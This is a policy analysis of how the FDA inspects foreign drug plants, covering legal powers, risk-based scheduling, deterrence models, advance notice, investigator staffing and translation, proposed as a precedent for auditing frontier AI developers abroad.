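# FDA inspections of foreign drug plants as a precedent for auditing AI developers abroad

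## How the FDA inspects drug plants abroad

When a country sets safety rules for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), some of the companies it wants to regulate will be abroad, and someone has to check what they do there. This matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A regulator can usually ask a court to order a domestic company to let inspectors in, but it has no such power abroad, so a foreign developer needs some other reason to give an auditor access.

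The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is responsible for the safety of every drug sold in the United States, wherever it is made. As of September 2023, 58 percent of the plants registered to supply the US market were overseas, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. For decades, the FDA has worked without the power to force its way into a plant in India or China, but it can block the plant's drugs from the US market.

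The FDA is also a candidate precedent because it checks conduct as well as products. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2008) noted that a test at the border cannot reliably establish whether a drug is safe or of good quality, so the FDA looks at how the plant works. It checks the plant against good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally required controls on making, testing and keeping records of a drug. Much of what a safety rule would ask of an AI developer, such as careful testing before release or protection of the model against theft, may likewise not be evident from the finished product. GAO has also criticised the foreign inspection program in public since 1998, so the failures are on record along with the successes.

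One web search found no published work that compares FDA inspections with audits of AI developers abroad, so the parallel is best treated as a proposal. One clear weakness is that officials can stop drugs at ports, but anyone with an internet connection can download open weights (model parameters that a developer has published), and users can run them without the developer's involvement.

### From the catalogue to the reinspection

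Every plant that makes drugs for import into the United States must register with the FDA each year. The agency's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research combines these registrations with past inspection records and other data to list the plants subject to inspection.

The FDA has taken years to correct its list of foreign drug plants. In 2008, GAO found that the agency's registration database showed about 3,000 foreign plants, while its import database showed about 6,800. Some plants had registered without selling to the United States, because an FDA registration looks like an endorsement in some markets. Since 2018, local staff in the FDA's China office have telephoned newly registered Chinese plants to ask whether they ship drugs to the United States. That office, like the one in India, also has some resident investigators. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022), citing an FDA official, reports that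 about 40 percent of the inspections assigned to the China office in fiscal 2017 and 2018 were for plants not subject to inspection, and that the share fell below 10 percent in fiscal 2019.

The opposite error, in which a plant subject to inspection is missing from the FDA's list, is harder to fix. A Chinese plant may sell an active ingredient to a German manufacturer, which then ships a finished over-the-counter drug to the United States. The Chinese plant is subject to inspection but may never have registered, and FDA officials told GAO they believed there were a substantial number of such plants. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than drug plants, and they are much easier to identify, but a contractor one or two steps up a developer's supply chain could still be missing from a regulator's list.

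The FDA conducts preapproval inspections before it approves a new drug and for-cause inspections in response to a specific concern, such as a complaint. It also conducts surveillance inspections, which are routine checks of plants whose drugs are already on the market. Surveillance inspections are the closest match to a standing audit of an AI developer, and the FDA has to choose which plants to visit for them.

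The FDA chooses which plants to inspect based on risk. Until 2012, the law required it to inspect domestic plants every two years but set no comparable interval for foreign ones, so investigators often went abroad only when a company had applied to sell a new drug. Congress then replaced the two-year rule with a risk-based schedule for both. The FDA's model scores each plant on its facility, its product, and the time since its last inspection. The facility score reflects factors such as the type of plant and its inspection history. Other things being equal, a plant that makes sterile injectable drugs ranks higher than one that makes tablets, because contamination in an injection can do serious harm. Since fiscal 2021, the model has also adjusted scores for plants in countries with better compliance rates.

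Whatever a plant's risk score, the FDA treats an inspection as mandatory if the plant has never had a surveillance inspection or has gone five years without one. FDA officials told GAO that such plants pose a significant risk of uncertain size. The rule is sensible for any inspectorate that ranks by known risk, because without it inspectors would keep returning to the plants they already know.

GAO reported that the FDA's catalogue for fiscal 2020 held about 4,200 plants, foreign and domestic. The FDA estimated that it could carry out 1,500 surveillance inspections that year. It assigned 450 to mandatory plants and the other 1,050 to the highest-scoring plants in the rest of the catalogue. That left about 2,700 plants, nearly two-thirds, out of the year's plan. FDA officials said that under this system every plant would be inspected at least once every five years, but this holds only while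 the agency has enough investigators to inspect all the mandatory plants. Plants it misses carry over to the next year. The pandemic halted most inspections in March 2020, halfway through the fiscal year.

Before sending inspectors to a foreign plant, the FDA checks whether a trusted foreign regulator has already inspected it. Under mutual recognition agreements with European regulators, the FDA can use their inspection reports instead of visiting the plant itself. It did so 29 times in fiscal 2018 and more than 160 times in fiscal 2020. FDA staff read each report and assign their own result.

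FDA investigators inspect the remaining plants. Some live in the United States and travel to the plants, while others work from the FDA's foreign offices. In a surveillance inspection, they examine the plant-wide systems for materials, quality control, production, facilities and equipment, packaging and labelling, and laboratory controls. They read and copy records, take photographs and collect samples.

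The FDA has varied how much notice it gives foreign drug plants before an inspection. For preannounced inspections, it has given up to 12 weeks' notice in the past, and it gives 8 weeks or more in its current pilot program. In the pilot, "unannounced" means with 72 hours' notice or less, including none. In June 2024 the FDA said it still generally contacted most foreign drug plants before inspecting them, but in May 2025 it announced that it would make more unannounced inspections abroad.

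Before leaving, the FDA investigator must give the plant a written list of the objectionable conditions he or she has seen, called a Form 483. The investigator sees the plant only during the visit and has to infer the rest from its records. By contrast, people have proposed embedded evaluators for AI, outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access.

The FDA then puts the inspection into one of three classes:

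- no action indicated, where the investigator found no deficiencies or only insignificant ones;
- voluntary action indicated, where there are deficiencies but the FDA leaves the plant to correct them;
- official action indicated (OAI), where the deficiencies are serious enough to warrant regulatory action.

Reviewers at FDA headquarters can make an investigator's classification of an inspection more or less severe, and the classification affects what the agency does next. In its first report on the program, in 1998, GAO found that reviewers often chose a milder classification, and that the FDA was then less likely to return to verify that the plant had fixed the problem.

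After a serious inspection result, the FDA may send a warning letter that sets out the violations and asks for corrections. McGuireWoods' *FDA to Expand Unannounced Inspections of Foreign Facilities* (2025), a client briefing by a US law firm, describes a typical case from February 2025, in which a manufacturer in Chengdu had used incoming materials without testing the identity of each shipment. The FDA can also place the plant under an import alert, a notice that allows officials to detain its products at the border without examining them. The agency sometimes exempts named drugs from the alert so that they can keep entering the country, usually to avert a shortage.

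The last step is reinspection, and the early record is poor. From inspections in fiscal 2002 through 2007, the FDA issued 15 warning letters to foreign plants. By July 2008 it had accepted the corrections at 11 of them, mostly after reading documents the plants supplied. GAO found that investigators had since returned to only four of the 11. Three of those visits took place four to five years after the original inspection, although the FDA had recommended one year, and were made because a new drug application named the plant. At three of the four plants, investigators found the promised fixes in place but also found new deficiencies. These figures predate the risk-based schedule and are weak evidence about current practice, but they show how easily an inspectorate can end up verifying corrections on paper.

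### What the law allows, and what happens when a plant refuses

Section 374 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code gives the FDA its power to inspect. An FDA officer who presents credentials and a written notice may enter, "at reasonable times", any factory that makes or holds drugs for interstate commerce. The officer hands over the notice on arrival, and for drug plants the law requires no advance warning. The officer may inspect records, processes and controls that bear on a possible violation. The law excludes financial and pricing data. It also excludes research data, except for certain categories such as data on new drugs. An AI law that copied the research exclusion without a similar exception would keep inspectors from seeing much of the evidence about a model's safety, because that evidence is research data.

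Section 374 neither names nor excludes foreign plants, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies to them. *U.S. FDA Plans to Increase the Number of Surprise Foreign Inspections* (2025), a briefing by the US law firm Sidley, states that the section does not apply abroad and that the FDA therefore usually coordinates with local health authorities before a visit. McGuireWoods, another US law firm, reports that the FDA interprets its authority as covering unannounced inspections of foreign plants that make drugs for US distribution. The argument for that interpretation is that the statute defines "interstate commerce" to include commerce between a US state and any place outside it. Neither firm cites a court decision on the point.

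The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to. Even if the FDA is right, section 374 gives its officers permission under US law only. It does not oblige Indian or Chinese police to help them enter a plant, and McGuireWoods also describes the FDA as arranging entry with the host government.

The FDA's leverage comes from section 501(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. 351(j)), which Congress added in 2012. Under this section, a drug counts as adulterated if the owner, operator or agent of the plant that made it "delays, denies, or limits an inspection, or refuses to permit entry or inspection", even if nobody shows that anything is wrong with the drug itself.

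Under section 381 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, the government must refuse admission to an imported drug that "appears" from samples "or otherwise" to be adulterated. The FDA does not have to prove adulteration, and "or otherwise" lets it rely on evidence other than a laboratory test, such as what an investigator saw at the plant or the plant's refusal to let the investigator in. The drug's owner or consignee receives notice and may give testimony. If the refusal stands, the drug must leave the country within 90 days or be destroyed.

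Together, these provisions make a foreign plant's drugs inadmissible if the plant keeps FDA inspectors out. A lawyer could argue that a plant cannot "refuse" an inspection that no one had authority to make, which would reopen the dispute over section 374. The FDA evidently disagrees, since its guidance on section 501(j), *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device Inspection* (2024), covers both foreign and domestic plants.

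That guidance is not binding, but it is the best account of what the FDA regards as obstruction, and much of it covers less obvious forms. A plant delays an inspection if it leaves the investigator in a conference room, without documents or the responsible staff, long enough to hinder the work. It denies one if it sends the staff home and claims that nothing is in production. It limits one if it stops the production line so that the investigator cannot watch it, or hands over a spreadsheet with columns missing or searching disabled. A plant that doesn't answer attempts to schedule a visit has refused inspection. In each case the FDA will consider a reasonable explanation. For example, it accepts that a translation may take time, or that an investigator must put on protective clothing before entering a sterile area. Drafters of an audit rule for AI developers could borrow the passages on electronic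 records almost unchanged.

Relying on reasonableness leaves room for argument about how long a delay is too long. Congress set a deadline for inspections of foreign food plants, but section 501(j) sets none for drugs. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspection of foreign food facilities*, a foreign food plant has refused an inspection if it does not permit one within 24 hours of the request, or within another period agreed with the government.

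The FDA can also ask for records before a visit or instead of one, and its guidance treats an unexplained failure to supply them as delaying or limiting an inspection. This lets it get some information about plants in places where its staff cannot travel. Before the pandemic, it had used this power for only 10 plants, which it would not routinely visit because of travel warnings.

Criminal law is a weaker tool abroad. The U.S. Code prohibits refusing an inspection "as authorized by section 374", so a prosecutor would first have to show that section 374 applies abroad. In 2012, Congress provided that US law reaches violations abroad when they involve products intended for import into the United States (U.S. Code, *Extraterritorial jurisdiction*, 2023). That helps a court hear the case, but it doesn't settle whether refusing an inspection in another country is a violation. McGuireWoods thinks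 the Department of Justice could charge a foreign company that withheld records, but it calls the ban on obstructing inspections underused and expects charges only where there is evidence of intent.

The FDA can inspect a foreign plant only if the plant consents, and plants consent because they want to sell to Americans. A company that doesn't sell to Americans can refuse without losing anything. The host government must also agree, at least by issuing visas, and may have its own reasons to refuse.

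## What theory says about notice, frequency and penalties

A foreign plant that wants to sell to Americans will usually let inspectors in, but it may still cut corners between visits. Testing every incoming shipment or replacing worn equipment costs money each year. A plant that skips this work keeps the money unless someone finds out and acts on it.

*Crime and punishment*, by the economist Gary Becker (1968), set out the standard account of this choice. Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts. A government can raise the expected loss from offending by spending more on detection or by punishing more severely.

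Inspection games are a branch of game theory in which both the inspector and the inspected party make choices. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, which began with arms control problems in the 1960s and now extends to auditing and environmental monitoring. In these games, the inspector has too few inspections to cover everything, and the inspected party may manipulate data to conceal a violation.

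A simple case is a passenger deciding whether to buy a train ticket. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, shows that the passenger gains nothing by dodging the fare once the chance of a check, multiplied by the fine, equals the fare. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, the operator would have to check one passenger in twenty. Munich's actual figures roughly satisfied this rule, so in theory the fines should have paid for the inspectors, but they covered only about half the cost. Avenhaus attributes this partly to habitual fare dodgers, who often recognised the inspectors before a check, which amounts to advance notice.

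### A condition for compliance

Drug inspections are less certain than ticket checks. An FDA investigator can visit a plant and miss the violation, or can report it without the plant losing any sales. Allowing for both possibilities, a plant that cares only about money will comply when

p × d × s × L ≥ c

where:

- p is the chance that the FDA inspects the plant in a given year;
- d is the chance that an investigator who visits sees the violation;
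- s is the chance that the finding leads to a real loss of the US market;
- L is what the plant loses if that happens;
- c is what the plant saves each year by not complying.

The left side is the plant's expected yearly loss from cheating. Because the terms multiply, a very low value for any one of them can keep that loss small even if the others are high. This can happen when penalties are severe but inspectors rarely come, or when they visit often but their findings have no consequences.

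The formula also implies that doubling the penalty deters as much as doubling the chance of an inspection. This may overstate the effect of penalties. Becker notes a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to a change in the probability of conviction than to a change in the punishment. Officials may also hesitate to impose a ban that would cause a shortage, so s may fall as L rises.

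False alarms also weaken deterrence. A plant gains less by complying if it can fail an inspection anyway, so deterrence depends on how much more likely a violator is to fail than a compliant plant. Avenhaus includes false alarms in a model of treaty verification. They deserve attention wherever standards are new and inspectors disagree about what counts as a violation, as they may in early audits of AI developers.

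### What surprise would change in India and China

Suppose losing the US market would cost a plant ten times what it saves in a year by cheating, so L = 10c. Suppose s is 0.6, and d is 0.4 for a preannounced inspection and 0.7 for an unannounced one. All these values are invented for illustration.

Only p comes from data. GAO counted 212 FDA inspections in India in fiscal 2023, against 592 plants subject to inspection, so p is about 0.36. China had 90 inspections for 487 plants, so p is about 0.18. The table gives the expected yearly loss from cheating as a multiple of c. The plant complies if that multiple is at least 1.

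| Country | p | Preannounced | Unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.36 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| China | 0.18 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Unannounced inspections make compliance the better choice for the Indian plant, but the Chinese plant is still better off cheating. To deter the Chinese plant, the FDA would have to make about 116 unannounced inspections a year in China instead of 90, or about 203 preannounced ones.

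The values of p are rough. Some plants had more than one inspection in the year, so the share of plants inspected was lower than the ratio suggests. The counts include preapproval and for-cause inspections as well as surveillance inspections, and the plant totals date from January 2024, shortly after the fiscal year ended. Because the FDA selects plants by risk, p also varies among plants within each country.

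Unannounced visits also take more staff. For safety, the FDA sends two investigators on each one in its pilot, whereas most foreign inspections used to need only one. If the switch halved the number of visits to India, the expected loss from cheating would be about 0.75c, slightly less than with preannounced visits at the old rate. Surprise therefore helps only if it raises d by a larger factor than it lowers p. Some unannounced visits also fail. GAO reports that in the pilot's first phase in India, investigators arrived at one plant that had gone out of business and another whose staff said it was not ready. They moved on to other plants the next day, so they lost little time.

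On the same numbers, even a plant with something to hide would seem to do better by letting the FDA in. Refusing entry makes its drugs inadmissible, while a violator that admits the investigators loses the market with a probability of only 0.24 (d × s) if the visit is preannounced and 0.42 if it is not. A penalty for refusal can therefore get investigators into a plant without making the plant comply with the rules.

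### Announcing the odds but not the date

An inspectorate can publish how often it will inspect while keeping the dates secret. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) analyses an inspector with a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period. The inspected party sees each visit and can count how many remain. If both sides choose at the same time, each randomises, and some violations occur. If the inspector instead commits in advance to the same random schedule, the inspected party obeys the rules while any visits remain.

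Suppose an inspector can visit a plant once in five years, and the visit is certain to expose any violation committed in the same year. If a violator who is caught loses as much as a successful one gains, von Stengel's formula gives a one-in-six chance of a visit in each of the first four years and a one-in-three chance in the fifth. The chance is higher in the last year because the plant is free to cheat once the visit is over. If the penalty is ten times the gain, the chance is one in fifteen in each of the first four years and eleven in fifteen in the last, because a small chance of a visit is enough to deter when the penalty is heavier.

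On this account, the FDA's way of choosing plants has a weakness. A plant's risk score rises with the time since its last inspection, so a low-risk plant that has just been inspected can reasonably expect no further visit for a few years. Adding a few randomly chosen return visits would make that expectation less reliable. An auditor of AI developers could do something similar by publishing the yearly chance of a visit and choosing the dates at random.

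Inspectors who arrive at random times may still find a violation too late to prevent harm. *Timely inspection and deterrence* makes it a separate requirement that the inspector detect the violation within a "critical time." At the FDA's fiscal 2023 inspection rate in China, the average gap between inspections would be about five and a half years. An AI developer could train and release several generations of models in that time.

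### What a plant can tidy and what lasts

How much notice matters depends on the kind of evidence inspectors examine. FDA investigators told GAO in 2019 that a plant with advance warning can clean its premises and write new operating procedures. They also said they could still find serious deficiencies on a preannounced visit by examining electronic records, which can show when someone created, changed or deleted an entry.

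Before a visit, a plant can tidy its floors, change the number of people on a production line and update the procedures in the binder, all of which describe the plant on the day of the visit. Raw laboratory data and audit trails, the automatic logs of who changed a record and when, last longer and show what the plant did months or years earlier. In the worked example, notice lowers d from 0.7 to 0.4, which assumes that a plant can tidy away three of every seven violations that an investigator would otherwise see. The drop should be much smaller for violations that leave a durable record. The 72 hours' notice that a plant may get before an "unannounced" visit is enough time to clean a room but probably not to reconstruct a year of test data.

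Lasting evidence partly makes up for infrequent visits. Suppose the Chinese plant is considering a single violation, such as releasing one failed batch, that would save it c. If the evidence disappears within a year, the chance of an inspection while it exists is 0.18. If the plant must keep an unaltered record for five years, the chance rises to about 0.64, assuming that each year's chance is independent. Even with preannounced visits, the expected loss is then about 1.5c, so the violation becomes unprofitable. Lasting evidence adds less deterrence for a plant that cheats every year, because the plant can lose the market only once.

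Advance notice can help inspectors review records. Three of the investigators GAO interviewed saw benefits in some cases, such as giving a plant time to assemble the necessary documents and staff before a preapproval inspection. An inspectorate could therefore announce its document reviews and keep its visits to the production floor unannounced.

The same distinction applies to AI developers, although classifying each fact is a matter of judgement. The table assumes eight weeks' notice.

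| Fact about the developer | What staff could change before the visit | What an auditor could check instead |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing of the safety team | Managers could move people onto the team temporarily | Payroll and project records for the past year |
| Access controls on model weights | An administrator could remove excess permissions in a day | Logs of who opened the files in earlier months |
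| Release procedures | Staff could write or revise them | Dated approvals from earlier releases |
| Safety tests before release | Staff could redraft the summary report | Raw outputs from the original tests |
| How the developer trained a model | Little, if the logs are complete and protected | Training logs, compared with computing bills for the same period |

A developer can easily tidy up staffing, access controls and written procedures before an announced visit, so an auditor who relied on seeing them in person would need to arrive unannounced. Raw test outputs and training logs should remain intact through a notice period, but only if the developer cannot rewrite them, which is hard to ensure when its own engineers run the logging systems. Copies held by someone else, such as a cloud provider, would be more convincing. An auditor would also need to know which records should exist, since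 a developer could leave an entire training run out of the files it hands over.

### Plants that fail without meaning to

The compliance condition describes a plant that weighs the risks and decides to cheat. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes inspection games from quality control and accident prevention, where no adversary acts strategically. FDA inspections have to address both strategic cheating and ordinary quality failures. GAO reported in 2019 that an investigator at one plant in India saw a live moth floating in raw material, and that staff kept using the material after the investigator pointed it out. A plant carefully planning to deceive an inspector is unlikely to have done that.

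In the ticket example, Avenhaus finds that unintentional violations, by passengers who leave a valid monthly pass at home, do not change the results significantly. This finding may not apply to drug plants. A passenger who forgets a pass knows the rules and can easily follow them next time, while the managers of a badly run plant may not know that they are breaking a rule, or may lack the skill to stop. A larger penalty gives them a reason to seek help but does not help them identify what to fix.

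The model also explains little about the many companies that would comply without much threat. *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on verification theory, acknowledges that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases. A drug plant may follow the rules because its customers insist on it or because its managers think it right. The condition is best read as a test of whether inspections would restrain a plant with no such reasons, and it cannot predict how many plants cheat.

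The benefit of inspecting a well-meaning but poorly run plant depends on p, d and the chance that the plant then fixes the problem for good. The Form 483 that an investigator leaves behind can serve as a list of repairs, and the investigator's questions may show staff what they had overlooked. Notice does less harm at such a plant, because staff who aren't trying to hide anything may use the weeks before a visit to find and correct real faults. The model leaves out all of this learning, so it probably understates the value of preannounced visits to plants that want to comply.

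## The official record: inspections, notice, staff and translators

The chance of an inspection has the best public data of any term in the compliance condition, and most of that data comes from GAO. GAO also reports on factors that affect what an investigator can see once inside, such as how much warning the plant had and who translates.

### How many plants the FDA inspects

For years the FDA inspected only a small share of the foreign plants on its list. GAO put the share at about 8 percent in its 2008 report, 11 percent in its 2010 report and 21 percent in its 2016 report. Foreign inspections rose from 625 in fiscal 2012 to 1,035 in fiscal 2016. From fiscal 2015 until the pandemic, the FDA conducted more inspections abroad than at home.

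Foreign inspections then fell to 935 in fiscal 2018. FDA officials attributed the fall partly to vacancies and partly to the errors in the list of foreign plants. When the FDA removed plants from the list, the next plants in the risk ranking were domestic, so it conducted fewer inspections abroad.

The table shows GAO's counts of inspections of all types for fiscal 2019 to 2023. The last column shows the number of fiscal 2023 inspections divided by the number of plants.

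| Location | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Plants, January 2024 | Inspections per 100 plants, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 305 | 155 | 9 | 83 | 212 | 592 | 36 |
| China | 167 | 30 | 25 | 17 | 90 | 487 | 18 |
| All foreign | 977 | 374 | 59 | 276 | 621 | 2,763 | 22 |
| United States | 694 | 376 | 306 | 487 | 444 | 1,980 | 22 |

In fiscal 2023, the FDA made more inspections per plant in India than in the United States, and fewer in China. The overall rate for foreign plants was the same as the domestic rate. Between fiscal 2019 and fiscal 2023, inspections fell by 36 percent both at home and abroad, so the staff shortage affects the whole inspectorate, not just the foreign program.

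China's low rate is recent. In fiscal 2019, the FDA carried out about 61 inspections per 100 plants in India, 42 in China and 39 in the United States. These rates use plant counts from June 2021, the nearest that GAO published. By fiscal 2023, inspections in China had fallen by 46 percent, while the number of Chinese plants on the list had grown from 397 to 487.

A low inspection rate does not always mean weak oversight. Germany had only 20 FDA inspections for 195 plants in fiscal 2023, but an agreement lets the FDA use German regulators' reports in place of its own visits, and the table leaves those reports out. The FDA has no such agreement with China.

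The pandemic showed how quickly an inspectorate that depends on travel can stop working. From March to October 1, 2020, the FDA made three foreign inspections, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the two previous years. Staff who already lived abroad could do a little more. The China office resumed some high-priority inspections in October 2020, and most of the 18 foreign inspections over the next seven months took place in China. The FDA also temporarily posted extra investigators to both offices so that they would not have to quarantine for each trip from the United States. Even so, the FDA made only 17 inspections in China in fiscal 2022, when China's COVID-19 restrictions were still delaying visits.

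The FDA gave priority to urgent for-cause and preapproval inspections, so routine surveillance was disrupted most. The resulting backlog then distorted the choice of plants to inspect. Plants that the FDA had to inspect under its five-year rule accounted for 30 percent of the surveillance inspections planned for fiscal 2020 and more than 80 percent for fiscal 2022. In fiscal 2024 the FDA planned shorter inspections for some low-risk plants, and the share of higher-risk plants in its plan rose for the first time since the pandemic began. An AI inspectorate with a similar rule would need some spare capacity to recover from an interruption.

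The change in the mix of inspections also affected the results. GAO reports that 30 percent of inspections in fiscal 2021 ended in an OAI classification, up from 13 percent in fiscal 2019, but the number of OAI classifications did not increase. A larger share of the FDA's inspections were at plants it already suspected. A failure rate can therefore rise because inspectors visit different plants, even if compliance has not changed.

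The total was still low in fiscal 2024. FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time*, a summary of the FDA's annual quality report, gives 989 drug quality inspections that year, compared with more than 1,300 in fiscal 2019. The FDA's count is narrower than GAO's, which was 1,671 for fiscal 2019, so the two can't be compared directly. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, an FDA official later told an industry meeting that the agency had not been able to make surveillance visits every two years and that there was "less predictability about when we will come". That unpredictability may help deterrence, as long as plants cannot work out the schedule themselves.

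### Notice and time on site

Before the pandemic, the FDA almost never gave plants in the United States notice of an inspection, but it gave most foreign plants about 12 weeks. FDA officials told GAO that no rule required them to warn foreign plants. They did so to avoid wasted trips, to get the plant's help with travel arrangements and to keep investigators safe.

How much notice a foreign plant received depended mainly on where the investigator lived. FDA officials gave these estimates for fiscal 2018:

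| Investigator | Usual notice | Share of inspections |
|---|---|---|
| China office | 5 business days for surveillance, none for cause | 27 percent of those in China |
| India office | 3 to 5 days, sometimes 30 minutes | 10 percent of those in India |
| Based in the United States | About 12 weeks | 73 percent in China, 90 percent in India, all elsewhere |

These are estimates because the FDA's database had no field for notice until June 2020. In July 2020, the agency began announcing all inspections, domestic and foreign, as a COVID-19 precaution.

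Of the 18 investigators GAO interviewed for its 2019 testimony, 14 saw drawbacks in announcing foreign inspections and 12 generally preferred unannounced ones. One pointed out that the FDA had no data comparing announced and unannounced inspections. From fiscal 2012 to 2018, investigators found deficiencies in 64 percent of foreign inspections, most of which were announced, and in 59 percent of domestic inspections, almost all of which were unannounced. Foreign plants may have had more problems to begin with, so the similar rates do not rule out that notice affected the results.

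Investigators who traveled from the United States also had less time. They usually made two or three inspections back to back on a three-week trip, sometimes in three different countries. Extending one inspection would have cut into the next, and one investigator said only a very bad finding would justify a longer trip. Some saved time by starting with the areas where the previous inspection had found problems. Investigators based in India or China generally had one inspection scheduled at a time and could stay longer if they found something. In the compliance condition, a fixed return date lowers d, the chance that an investigator sees a violation, even when the visit is a surprise.

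The FDA's practice on notice has since changed considerably, at least in its foreign offices. *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, an August 2026 post by two senior FDA officials, Miller and Zeta, gives the totals and percentages below. The numbers in brackets are approximate and are calculated from them.

| Foreign office | Inspections, fiscal 2025 | Unannounced | Inspections, fiscal 2026 to date | Unannounced |
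|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 139 | 47 percent (65) | 76 | 87 percent (66) |
| China | 192 | 19 percent (36) | 114 | 61 percent (70) |

In China, the number of unannounced inspections roughly doubled. In India, the number hardly changed, and the unannounced share rose because the office made far fewer preannounced inspections, about 10 compared with 74. The post appeared about two months before the fiscal year ended. If the counts run to the end of July, both offices were inspecting more slowly than in fiscal 2025, by about a third in India and over a quarter in China. The FDA sent two investigators on each unannounced visit in its pilot, which may explain part of the decline, but Miller and Zeta do not discuss this.

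Fewer visits could cancel out the benefit of surprise. Using the worked example's invented values of d (0.4 with notice and 0.7 without), the deterrent effect of the offices' inspections would have fallen by about a fifth in India and a tenth in China. These estimates could change if the offices made many inspections late in the year, or if surprise improves detection by more than the example assumes.

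The percentages also leave out inspections by staff based in the United States, who made most foreign drug inspections in 2019. According to GAO, the foreign offices made only about 11 percent that year, or roughly 107. The 87 percent figure for unannounced inspections in India therefore does not cover all FDA inspections there.

The offices' new totals are hard to reconcile with GAO's figures. Together the two offices made 331 inspections in fiscal 2025. The FDA has said it expects each drug investigator posted abroad to make about 15 a year, so even if all 16 posts in the two offices had been filled, the total would have been about 240. The new totals may include inspections of food or device plants, or inspections by temporary staff. Miller and Zeta do not say which products the totals cover.

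Later accounts are similar and add little. RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* reports that a senior FDA official announced the increase, and it describes the inspections as drug inspections. News India Times' *US Regulator Steps Up Surprise Inspections At Indian Drugmakers*, citing RAPS, gives the same 87 and 47 percent for India, but for a fiscal year ending on March 31. That date is probably a mistake, since the FDA's fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30. The percentages match those published in August, so they may not cover the full year.

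### Why the FDA cannot keep its investigators

Three groups of investigators inspect foreign drug plants. The largest is a general pool in the United States, which also does most domestic inspections. A smaller group, the dedicated foreign drug cadre, is also based in the United States but inspects only abroad. The third works from the India and China offices. GAO counted these vacancies:

| Group | Vacant, November 2021 | Vacant, June 2024 |
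|---|---|---|
| General pool | 20 | 37 of about 230 |
| Foreign drug cadre | 10 of 20 | 3 of 21 |
| India office | 1 of 6 | 4 of 7 |
| China office | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

Staffing in the cadre improved after the FDA let investigators try the work for six months. Three of the five investigators who accepted the trial in 2022 stayed on. By June 2024, three people had accepted tentative offers for the foreign offices but had not yet arrived.

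Hiring has not solved the problem. From the start of fiscal 2022 to June 2024, the FDA hired 105 investigators into the general pool and lost 105. New investigators typically need two to three years before they can inspect a foreign plant alone, so replacing an experienced investigator reduces capacity in the meantime. In June 2024, 36 percent of the general pool were not yet ready to inspect alone abroad. Senior investigators also make fewer inspections while they train new ones. The foreign offices and the cadre recruit from the general pool, so losses from it eventually affect them too.

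FDA officials gave travel as the main reason investigators leave, followed by pay. Training, workload and strain on family life also contributed. One investigator left home on a Thursday and spent 41 hours in transit to start an inspection in China on Monday. Another described being assaulted on a foreign trip. Of the 105 who left the pool, 61 percent took other jobs within the FDA. At least 42 percent of those who transferred to other FDA centers moved for the same salary, which suggests that better pay alone would not have kept them.

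The FDA has begun to raise its salary limits and improve training, but as of GAO's November 2024 report it had no full plan to reduce travel. Officials said that fewer weeks abroad would mean fewer inspections and missed targets. GAO replied that the loss of experienced staff was already making the agency miss them. Efficiencies can also make investigators' jobs harder. As the FDA relied more on European regulators' reports, its investigators made fewer trips to Europe, and a larger share of their travel was to India and China.

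Posts in China have further drawbacks. Three staff members cut their assignments short under the country's strict COVID-19 policy. FDA officials said that employees still feared new lockdowns and the arbitrary enforcement of local and national security laws. New Chinese laws on espionage and national security and a new visa process also slowed the unannounced-inspection pilot. Other US agencies have had trouble filling posts in China. Auditors of a Chinese AI developer might be even harder to recruit, since they would ask for technical records that the authorities could regard as sensitive.

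Even willing candidates can take a long time to arrive. They need medical and security clearances, and those going to the India office also need a week of security training, which has few places. One investigator reached the China office nearly two years after the FDA accepted their application.

The staffing figures predate the cuts of 2025. In March of that year, the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, announced plans to cut about 3,500 full-time posts at the agency, nearly 18 percent of its fiscal 2024 total. GAO's *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities* (2026) notes that the government had not published details of the changes by December 2025, so their effect on drug investigators is unclear. The FDA had also not yet implemented GAO's recommendation to address the causes of attrition.

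The same report shows that shortages persisted while the FDA's staff roughly doubled, from 9,818 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2008 to 19,744 in fiscal 2024. Most of the growth in funding came from company fees, which the law reserves for certain activities and which usually come with targets, such as deadlines for reviewing applications. A legislature that funded AI audits through fees on developers would need to make sure the money could pay for routine visits as well as approvals.

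### Who translates

An investigator who does not speak the local language usually relies on a translator provided by the plant, who may be an employee, a consultant or someone hired for the visit. Of the 18 investigators in GAO's 2019 interviews, 14 had concerns about these arrangements, and 11 questioned the accuracy of what they were told. An employee has a conflict of interest and may lack the technical vocabulary. One investigator said outside consultants sometimes seemed to be coaching the plant's staff during the inspection.

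Language barriers are greatest in parts of Asia such as China and Japan. Investigators had less trouble in India, where English was more common among plant staff and in documents. One Chinese plant had promised English-speaking staff, but the investigator found none and interviewed staff using a translation app on a phone. Translation also slows inspections, which is a problem when the investigator has a scheduled flight home.

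The FDA has used local employees of its China office as translators on unannounced for-cause inspections in China. Investigators valued this, but an official said the agency could not afford it for every visit. An independent interpreter is more useful when an inspection is unannounced, because the plant has had no time to find a competent one.

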